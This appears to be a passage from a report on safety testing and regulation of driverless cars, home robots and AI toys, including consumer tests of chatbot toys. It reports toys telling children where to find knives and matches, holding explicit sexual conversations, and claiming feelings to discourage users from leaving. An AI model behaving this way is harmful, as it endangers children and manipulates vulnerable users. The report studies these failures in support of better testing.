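Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it can't, at least where people need very high confidence. They suggest the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. That would make them about as safe as commercial aircraft, where a catastrophic failure must be rarer than once in a billion hours.

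Their argument starts from the result that a system which has run for n hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. This assumes that every failure rate r was equally plausible at the start. After the first n hours, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−rn), because high rates would probably have caused a failure already. The chance of surviving another n hours is the average of e^(−rn) over all rates, weighted by plausibility, which is exactly one half.

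To be confident that a driverless car would run safely for a billion hours, testers would need about a billion hours of testing, which is roughly 115,000 years of nonstop driving for one car and more than a century for 1,000 cars. The tests would also have to reproduce real driving accurately, and the roads and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

Aircraft makers avoid this problem by combining testing with an examination of the design that is close enough to make them confident it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. In the first year, when few copies are in use, 100,000 safe hours might be enough, which would require only 10,000 hours of testing. Each year's experience then supports the next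 year's use.

However, nearly all of that confidence comes from examining the design. Assuming the worst possible failure rate for the remaining 5%, the chance of getting through the next 10n hours is about 96%, barely above the 95% engineers had before testing. If they were only 50% confident in the design, the same test would leave a chance of about 60%. High confidence in the design is hard to justify for driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody understands the inner workings of a large neural network well enough to justify the 95%. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also concludes that AI doesn't fit conventional safety standards and needs other kinds of safety argument.

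Koopman also rejects building confidence year by year if it rests only on tests and growing experience, and he points out that this approach exposes the earliest users to the most risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face more risk but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the beginning. A robotaxi's early risk also falls on pedestrians, who never agreed to it, so the first stage should be small and slow enough to keep the risk tolerable for them too.

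Their main solution is to rely less on the learned parts. A simpler system, which they call a guard, checks the car's decisions and steps in when one is unsafe. Volvo's emergency braking could have done this in Uber's car. For some hazards, the guard doesn't need machine learning. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside permitted airspace, and similar software could keep a robotaxi out of freeway lanes on a closure list.

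Most road hazards are harder to guard against because the guard also has to detect them. Emergency braking does little about a car approaching from the side, and a guard that brakes at every shadow will cause crashes. If the main system and the guard each fail once in 10,000 dangerous situations, they would fail together once in 100 million, but only if their failures were independent. Something that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car, as happened with Cruise.

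Testing can't show that a machine that learns from data is as safe as an aircraft. But a city may reasonably let a driverless car carry the public if it is several times safer than human drivers, and that is a much easier claim to support. The developer then has to keep looking for faults after release. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps running in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

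To find faults before they hurt anyone, a developer can monitor the smaller claims in its safety case. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for these measurements, called safety performance indicators. If one claim is that cars recognise a closed freeway lane from 570 feet away, the developer can record the distance at which they recognise each one. If that distance starts to fall after an update, the operator can take the cars off freeways before one drives into a closed lane.

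## What should be tested before a social robot enters a home?

A robot maker can't visit every home its product will enter, whereas engineers can drive a test car along the streets where it will carry passengers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who warns that homes can be full of children, pets and clutter, with changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid robots are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems needed to learn from failures. His company may benefit if robot makers believe this, but homes vary more than streets, which have lanes and traffic rules.

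Testing should begin with bodily injury, because a robot can burn or crush someone however well it talks.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure that factory robots working beside adults may apply to each part of the body. According to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), it has separate thresholds for quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part, and transient contact, a brief blow. For an adult's chest, the limit is 140 newtons (N) for clamping, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, and 280 N for a blow.

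The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of earlier studies.

Designers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. The highest permitted speed is v = F ÷ √(μk), where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the moving masses of the person and the robot. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N per metre. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 2 kg:

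- 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/2, so μ ≈ 1.9 kg
- v = 280 ÷ √(1.9 × 25,000) ≈ 1.3 metres per second

If a frail person could tolerate only half the force, and their chest were equally stiff, the arm would have to move at half the speed. But the Mainz experiments didn't measure how much force a frail person or a child can tolerate, because the volunteers were healthy adults.

Pain is also a less reliable warning in a home. A healthy adult usually feels pain well before an injury, but an older person's thin skin may tear before it hurts, and someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing. Someone lying in bed also can't step back from a robot arm as a factory worker can, so a contact that would be a brief blow in a factory may become clamping. The chest limit for clamping is half the limit for a brief blow.

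A 2016 collision between a security robot and a 16-month-old boy in a Silicon Valley shopping mall shows another gap. The boy's parents said the robot, a Knightscope K5 weighing about 300 pounds, knocked him down and ran over his foot without stopping. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it. If one wheel carried a quarter of the robot's weight, it would press down with about 330 N. The factory limits allow 130 N on an adult's lower leg and include no value for feet.

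To find out which account was plausible, Knightscope needed to test the robot with child-sized dummies that ran backwards, fell over and lay in front of its wheels. Adult dummies standing still would not have been enough. The mall's decision to take its robots off patrol while the cause was in dispute was sensible, especially since human guards could do the same job.

Force limits don't prevent every pinching injury. Under the European toy standard EN 71-1, a hinge gap wide enough for a 5 mm rod must also be wide enough for a 12 mm rod, so that a child's finger can't get stuck. The gap at a robot's elbow changes width as the arm moves, so testers should check it through the arm's whole range of movement.

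### What do the standards for home robots require?

The main international standard, ISO 13482 (2014), covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that carry people and robots that physically assist them. The maker has to identify hazards, including batteries, moving parts, instability and wrong decisions by the robot. The maker should remove each hazard through the design if possible, then add protective functions such as an emergency stop, and use warnings only for what remains. The standard excludes toys, so it doesn't cover a talking teddy bear, even one that runs the same software as a care robot.

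ISO is revising the standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed version covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a problem. Enforcement is a job for governments, but he is right about the limits and test methods, because without them two laboratories could test the same robot and reach opposite conclusions.

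UL 3300, an American standard, suits many social robots better. It covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, and deals with fire, electric shock and injuries from moving parts. Like ISO 13482, it mainly addresses physical injury, so a robot that gives terrible advice could still meet it.

Existing standards don't fully cover walking robots. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that must actively balance, including those on two legs. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a January 2026 start for the European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

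The draft standard is the only one that deals with a walking robot's balance in detail, but even when finished it will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For homes, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482.

The obvious danger is that the robot will fall, which can happen because of an emergency stop, a rug, a cat or a flat battery. Humanoids from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*. If an experienced company keeps its robots behind a barrier even among trained adults, another company needs strong evidence of safety before it puts one in a frail person's home.

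Researchers have developed an algorithm that predicts a humanoid robot's fall more than a second in advance, and a library of falling movements that protect the robot. In a home, avoiding people is more important than protecting the robot. Testers should push the robot, trip it and cut its power near a seated dummy, then measure where it lands and how hard it hits. Until it reliably sits down or falls away from people, its operating domain should exclude rooms where frail people sit within its reach.

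### What has research neglected?

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* is a scoping review, a survey that maps what researchers have studied. It began with 3,973 records from three databases and, after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, kept 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, 50 of them from 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, and far fewer with cybersecurity or with standards and regulation.

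The scoping review also cites an earlier survey of research on people working with robots. More than half of the studies surveyed mentioned no specific safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures during their experiments. These omissions make the results hard to use as evidence that a product is safe, though they don't prove the experiments were dangerous.

Some results look better in a laboratory than they would in a home. One system in the review classified physical contact in less than 20 milliseconds with 99.6% accuracy. At that accuracy, a home robot touched 200 times a day would still misread a touch about six times a week. Mistaking a collision for a hug could injure someone, while the reverse error only makes the robot stop, so each error needs its own pass mark.

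The review covers only published research in English and did not assess the quality of the studies. Companies may have done tests that they never published, but a buyer can't rely on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Could a stranger take control of the robot?

Security is one of the neglected subjects, and security flaws can make all the physical tests irrelevant. The review describes a study of two humanoid service robots with serious vulnerabilities in the WebSocket connections that carried their control commands.

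In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 humanoid. The robots received their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and all of them accepted the same encryption key. Anyone nearby who knew the key could hide a command in the Wi-Fi name or password, and the robot would run it with full privileges. One compromised robot could then attack others within range.

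Before release, the maker should hire people to try to take over the robot through every connection it has. The robot should fail the test if they can move a motor or access the camera without permission. The maker should also assume that someone will eventually succeed. A separate controller that network commands can't change should limit the robot's speed and force so that it can't hit hard even if hijacked.

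Updates need the same care, because an attacker who alters one could switch off collision avoidance. The review recommends encrypting and signing updates, and having the robot check its software whenever it starts.

### How did AI toys perform in consumer tests?

Conversation is harder to test than force, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys. One, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test, so they examined the other three for unsuitable content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls. They asked the toys about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, both early in a conversation and over periods of ten minutes to an hour.

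| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | Refused most questions but said where to find plastic bags | Talked about dying in battle in Norse myths but refused to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3, a small wheeled robot | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little to hold a long conversation |
| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced new sexual topics |

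Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it also explained step by step how to light a match.

Murray and colleagues raised some of the sexual topics themselves, using words they admit a child would be unlikely to use. Their tests therefore show that the toy could have sexual conversations, but not how often it would have them with a child. Still, a children's toy shouldn't be able to have such conversations at all, and Kumma made them more explicit without much pressure.

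OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Miko's poor memory made it a duller companion but also less likely to drift into an unsuitable subject. A companion robot for a lonely adult needs a good memory, so its maker has to test it over much longer periods.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu. Researchers at the American children's media group used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13 and combined set questions with free play. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including risky advice, unsafe role play, and content about self-harm and drugs.

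Common Sense Media compares this with a survey in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. The two figures can't be compared, because the first is a share of outputs in tests that included difficult questions and the second is a share of parents. A more useful finding is that 33% of these parents didn't know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, so a maker that waits for complaints will miss many inappropriate remarks.

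Privacy tests should check what the robot records and where it sends the recordings. One of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested listened constantly and surprised them by joining a nearby conversation. A push-to-talk button would prevent this in a toy, but someone who has fallen across the room from a care robot couldn't reach the button. The care robot could instead process sound on its own hardware and send nothing out until it detects a cry for help. Testers can verify this by monitoring its internet traffic while people talk nearby.

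### Did a week of re-testing fix the teddy bear?

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models within days of the PIRG report in November 2025. FoloToy, based in Singapore, stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys.

FoloToy soon put the toys back on sale, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety software (Landymore, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids*). The company carried out the review itself and said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system. Its description of the week does not include the number of test conversations, a pass mark or an error rate.

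Some outside evidence suggested that the changes worked. In December, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). By then, the bear was running on OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models (Landymore, *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*), so the improvement could have come from FoloToy's filters, the new models or both. If FoloToy changes the model again, it needs to repeat the tests.

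A week can be long enough for safety testing. If the bear still produced sexual content in 1 of every 50 hour-long conversations, ten test conversations would miss the problem 82% of the time, but 150 would miss it only 5% of the time. A company could run 150 in a day by having software play the child, then have people check the transcripts and repeat some of the conversations aloud. FoloToy should have published the results of such a test before it resumed sales.

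Withdrawing one toy also left similar products on sale. In December, PIRG found that Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, also discussed sexual practices, though it took about 20 minutes to do so, compared with 10 for Kumma. Alilo advertised the bunny as using an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no activity from Alilo's domain. A model provider can't reliably cut off a toy's access if it doesn't know the toy uses its model.

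### What does a maker owe to someone who is attached to a robot?

Some toys discouraged the researchers from leaving. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they went away, it answered that it "would feel very sad". Landymore adds that it claimed to be alive and sentient. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, while 56% explicitly didn't. Some companions limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child who plays for more than an hour a day will lose access before the month ends unless the parents pay.

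Emotional attachment to a robot can make its harmful advice more persuasive, though an isolated adult may reasonably enjoy a robot's company. Tuovinen describes two suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots. Each person had reportedly become emotionally attached to the chatbot. These cases don't prove that attachment caused the harm, but they are a good reason to include long, affectionate conversations in safety tests.

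Testers can easily check whether the robot says goodbye and stops talking when the user says goodbye, as it should. Dependence on the robot takes longer to measure. In a trial lasting several months, researchers could record how much time users spend with other people and compare them with similar people who have no robot. If the robot's users start to see their friends less, the maker should change the design before selling it.

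Attachment also makes a shutdown more painful. Tuovinen cites research in which people who lost an AI companion felt intense grief, much as they might after a death. Embodied, an American company, sold an $800 companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten. In December 2024, the company announced it was closing after an investor withdrew from a funding round. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so parents had to tell their children that their robot would stop talking.

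No error caused Moxie's shutdown, so safety rules that apply only after an error would not have helped its owners. The shutdown took away a robot that children loved, whereas the mall could remove its security robot after an injury without upsetting many people.

A user's attachment to a dangerous robot doesn't justify leaving it on. An adult may choose to keep a companion that is sometimes rude, but not one whose battery could set fire to a block of flats, and a young child can't judge either risk. The maker should still preserve whatever is safe. It can disable a defective arm and leave the voice working, or replace dangerous conversation with a few fixed phrases while the family explains what has happened.

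Children need to know that they didn't cause the robot to leave. A person with dementia may forget the explanation and ask for the robot again the next day, so carers need notice and a substitute, such as a regular visit or a soft toy. If the robot is part of a patient's therapy, the clinician should know before the robot stops.

A company that closes for business reasons owes its customers more notice, because nobody is in danger while the robots keep running. Former Embodied staff worked on OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run their Moxie robots from a computer at home. A maker should prepare similar software before it sells the first robot, and set aside enough money to close gradually. If servers cost $5 a month per robot, six months of service would cost $30, less than 4% of Moxie's price.

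### What do the rules require?

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed binding rules for AI services that imitate a human personality. The draft called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. It also called for notice before a provider withdraws the service, which would have helped Moxie's owners.

In July 2026, two Chinese industry bodies issued a voluntary initiative on humanoids for emotional companionship, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Days earlier, UBTech had launched its lifelike U1 robots, which had more than 13,000 pre-orders. UBTech says they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", but that label will do little to prevent dependence if the robots behave like partners, so regulators should judge how they behave.

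The European Union's AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. From August 2030, a new toy safety regulation will also require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. Toys that talk to children are already on sale, so responsible makers should start these assessments now.

American law protects children's privacy better than it regulates what AI toys say to them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a company collects personal data online from a child under 13. A company could obtain that consent and still sell a toy that tells a child where to find knives. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter to the Federal Trade Commission about AI toys and the Act, citing an Amazon search for such toys that produced over 2,000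 results.

States have begun to set rules. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. According to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), the state Senate then unanimously passed a bill to stop chatbots from exposing children to sexually explicit material and sent it to the Assembly. In Congress, a bipartisan group of senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. A ban would be simpler to enforce than a conversation test, but it would remove any toy that proved safe and useful.

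### A test plan for a companion robot

Suppose a company wants to sell 10,000 small wheeled robots to older people who live alone. The robot chats, reminds people to take their medication and is light enough to hold. The test plan below covers one failure of each kind, but a full plan would also include falls, calls for help and security.

| Hazard | Test | Pass mark | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
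| Hardware defect: a faulty charging circuit overheats the battery | Charge and discharge 30 batteries 1,100 times, then disable the main charging control and cover the robot with a blanket | No smoke or fire, and no outer surface above 43 °C | An electrical safety laboratory |
| Software defect: reminders come late, twice or not at all | Simulate a year of reminders, with clock changes, power cuts and lost internet connections | Every reminder comes once, within five minutes of the right time | Testers at the company who didn't write the code |
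| Conversational failure: the robot gives dangerous medical advice | Ask 300 different medical questions in conversations of up to an hour, including some in slurred speech | No dangerous answers, and an offer to call for help in every emergency | Pharmacists and nurses, with actors playing the users |

The battery test uses 1,100 charges because a robot that runs nine hours a day, with three hours per charge, needs about that many in a year. UBTech lists a battery life of two to four hours for its U1 robots, so three hours is realistic for some machines. The 43 °C limit protects someone who falls asleep with the robot in their lap, since skin can burn at about that temperature if contact lasts for hours.

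If none of the 30 batteries catches fire, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1 in 10 such faults would cause a fire. If the charging fault occurs in 1 robot in 10,000 each year, the company can expect less than one fire every ten years. But if a bad batch of parts puts the fault into 500 robots, there could be up to 50 fires. So the company also has to test samples from each batch and take the whole batch out of use if one robot overheats.

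The reminder test doesn't require statistics, because the same code with the same inputs should behave the same way in every robot. A single wrong reminder is enough to block the release. Testers should pay special attention to the autumn clock change, because 1:30 a.m. happens twice that night and a robot that gives a reminder both times could lead someone to take a double dose. The company should repeat the whole simulation after every update.

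The conversation test is the least reassuring of the three. Even 300 good answers show only that the robot probably gives dangerous advice less than 1% of the time. If 10,000 users each ask one medical question a month, they could still get nearly 100 dangerous answers a month. Testing thousands more questions would help, but stopping the robot from composing its own answers about doses would be better. A simple program could recognise these questions and read out only the instructions a pharmacist has entered. Testers would then try to get past the program by rephrasing the question, mumbling or returning to the subject after half an hour of friendly talk.

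If dangerous advice still gets through after release, the company should switch off medical conversation in every robot the same day. Testers should rehearse the shutoff before the first sale and check that the reminders still arrive when the conversation is off.

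## How much of the testing should be independent of the developer?

Under the plan for the companion robot, an outside laboratory would test the battery and the company's own testers would check the medication reminders. But the company would still choose the laboratory, pay it and decide what to do with the results. A test is fully independent only if someone other than the developer also picks the scenarios, sets the pass mark and sees the failures. Few approval systems for driverless cars or robots require all of this, and the systems differ a lot in how much they leave to the maker.

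### Who approves a driverless car?

In the United States, NHTSA writes safety standards and carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. The European Union requires type approval, which means an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the American law firm Sidley. No American federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system drives, so a company has to certify a robotaxi's brakes and lights but not whether it will stop for a school bus.

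NHTSA wants to change this. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and ways to test them. The Office of Management and Budget lists the planned rule and says the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable. Morrison hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which looks optimistic. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that the agency had completed only six by 2022, all late. Its staff has fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554.

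California adds permits to the federal system. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to carry the public, and an ordinary car needs 50,000 test miles in each phase, according to the California DMV. Under the department's *Order to Adopt*, the application must describe a safety case and include records of collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars. The manufacturer also certifies that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars are safe. The department then decides whether the risk is unreasonable. It may consult outside experts about the safety case but doesn't have to. The $3,275 application fee would pay for a few days of an engineer's time, so a thorough outside review would need other funding.

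Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence about crash risk. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would average about 1.9, and would still have a 15% chance of finishing the phase without an injury crash. Meeting the requirement is better evidence that the company can run a test programme and report its results honestly.

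A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Waymo's *Passenger Safety Plan Update* (2024) lists four such approvals, the first in July 2019 and the last in August 2023. Over those four years, the state had far more evidence to judge than the minimum mileage would have provided.

A manufacturer must apply again before it adds a new type of road or a new area, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. For most cars, that means another 25,000 test miles. The requirement doesn't cover ordinary software updates, so a release like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses would need no new approval.

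European authorities look more closely at the product. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), national approval authorities, or technical services working for them, assess the automated driving system. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to use a small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's would take three years to register if all its cars were of one type. The regulation lifts the limit first for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

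For these parking systems, the approval authority sets the pass marks and can add scenarios. One test checks that the car stops for an object placed behind a curve on a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, but the manufacturer specifies its size. A company whose sensors miss a crawling toddler could therefore specify an object the size of a larger child and pass this test. The authority could still object, because the car has to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, but it would be simpler for the authority to choose the object.

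On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation that countries can build into any approval system. The other, draft UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the main requirements are audited safety management, monitoring after release, and driving at least as good as a competent human's. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must submit a safety case and show that their simulations are credible.

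Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If more than a fifth of the participating countries object, it won't take effect at all. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, as did ERTICO in *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but that is too early for Regulation 185. The global technical regulation has no effect in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

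The UN rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese delegate explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Morrison instead wants a standard that lets a manufacturer know "with certainty" whether its car complies. Two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, but engineers can tune a car to a published test. To make this harder, a regulator could publish the behaviours and pass marks but keep the exact layout of each test secret. In the United States it would probably have to publish the range of possible layouts too, because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective.

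Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three parts of Britain's system: type approval of the vehicle, separate authorisation for it to drive without a human, and regulation while it is in use. The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but full implementation is expected only in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government published ten draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran from June to September.

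The British cars will have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone, so assessors will probably need a model of an attentive driver, like the one Waymo uses in simulation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information, which is sensible given that Cruise lost its permits over this kind of omission.

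China uses outside laboratories earlier than most countries. Under national rules from 2021, a car must pass tests at a recognised third-party laboratory before it drives on public roads. It then needs at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing in an area before it can carry people there in a demonstration. Cities issue many of the permits, while the industry ministry approves car models for sale. In December 2025, the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for use on selected roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. China's delegate said at the UN in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

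| System | Who tests | Who allows the release | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | No approval needed |
| California | Manufacturer | DMV and utilities commission | New approval only for listed changes, such as a new type of road |
| European Union | Manufacturer, then the authority or its technical service | National approval authority | Manufacturer reports changes to the approved design, and the authority may retest |
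| Britain, from 2027 | Manufacturer, then government assessors | Transport Secretary | Monitoring while the cars are in use |
| China | Manufacturer and recognised laboratories | Ministries and cities | Ministry approves updates to Level 3 and higher functions |

### Who approves a robot?

Most robots face less outside scrutiny than cars. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, most manufacturers can still assess their own machines. An outside body must take part if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A care robot may therefore need the outside check if its arm stops when a learned system recognises a hand, but probably not if a simple pressure sensor stops the arm. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this rule covers a network that was trained before sale and no longer changes. The regulation also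 excludes most electrical household appliances, so it may not cover a small tabletop companion robot at all.

The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on self-assessment, even for systems it classes as high-risk. The main exception is biometrics, which includes systems that infer emotions from someone's face or voice. Providers of these systems need an outside assessment unless they have fully followed the official technical standards. When the duties begin in December 2027, a robot that reads its owner's mood may therefore need an outside assessment. Bad advice about medicines is a greater danger to most users, but a robot that gives it may not need one unless its purpose makes it a medical device.

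### What did the aviation regulator leave to Boeing?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a regulator letting a manufacturer check its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it can delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

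The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. This tended to push the nose higher when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. To make the MAX handle like older models, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, used two kinds of measurement and could tilt the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees.

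During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act on just one sensor's reading of the angle of the oncoming air. It could also start again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it, so the limit applied to each activation rather than to the total.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below catastrophic, and so saw no need for a second sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB later found that the tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The FAA staff who agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual didn't know how powerful the system had become. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that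 the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the stabiliser's motor, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

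On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, again after a false sensor reading, and 157 people died. The pilots had switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day, European authorities on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA allowed flights again on 18 November 2020, on these conditions:

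- MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it with the control column.
- Airlines correct some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers first.
- Pilots train for the failure in a simulator.

The FAA's own tests also improved the repair. In June 2019, FAA pilots found in a simulator that a flight computer fault could push the nose down too, so Boeing redesigned the system to have its two computers check each other.

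Along with delegation, the FAA's outdated knowledge helps explain the crashes. The FAA had looked at an early version of MCAS, but Boeing later changed the software. A regulator that examines a robotaxi's first release and hears about later ones only through recalls could be in the same position every month. After the crashes, Congress barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

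Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's certificate. After the crashes, European regulators reviewed the MAX themselves and added conditions before letting it fly again. Regulation 185 has a similar weakness, because countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals, and one careless authority could let a faulty system into all of them. Authorities should be willing to retest a driving system that another country has approved without waiting for a crash.

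### Why might a developer's own tests mislead?

A developer loses money when a release fails testing, and its staff know this. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who checked work for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure. People under pressure can produce a misleading result without lying, for example by testing only in good weather or by stopping the search for faults once the system passes.

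Companies can also publish only their good results. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published about them. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative results. Anyone who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded, but the regulator had the records of all 74 and could see that only about half had.

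Outside assessors can face the same pressure if the company chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Outsiders hired by the company can still be candid, as the engineers Cruise hired were about the missed pedestrian, but it is safer not to depend on their candor.

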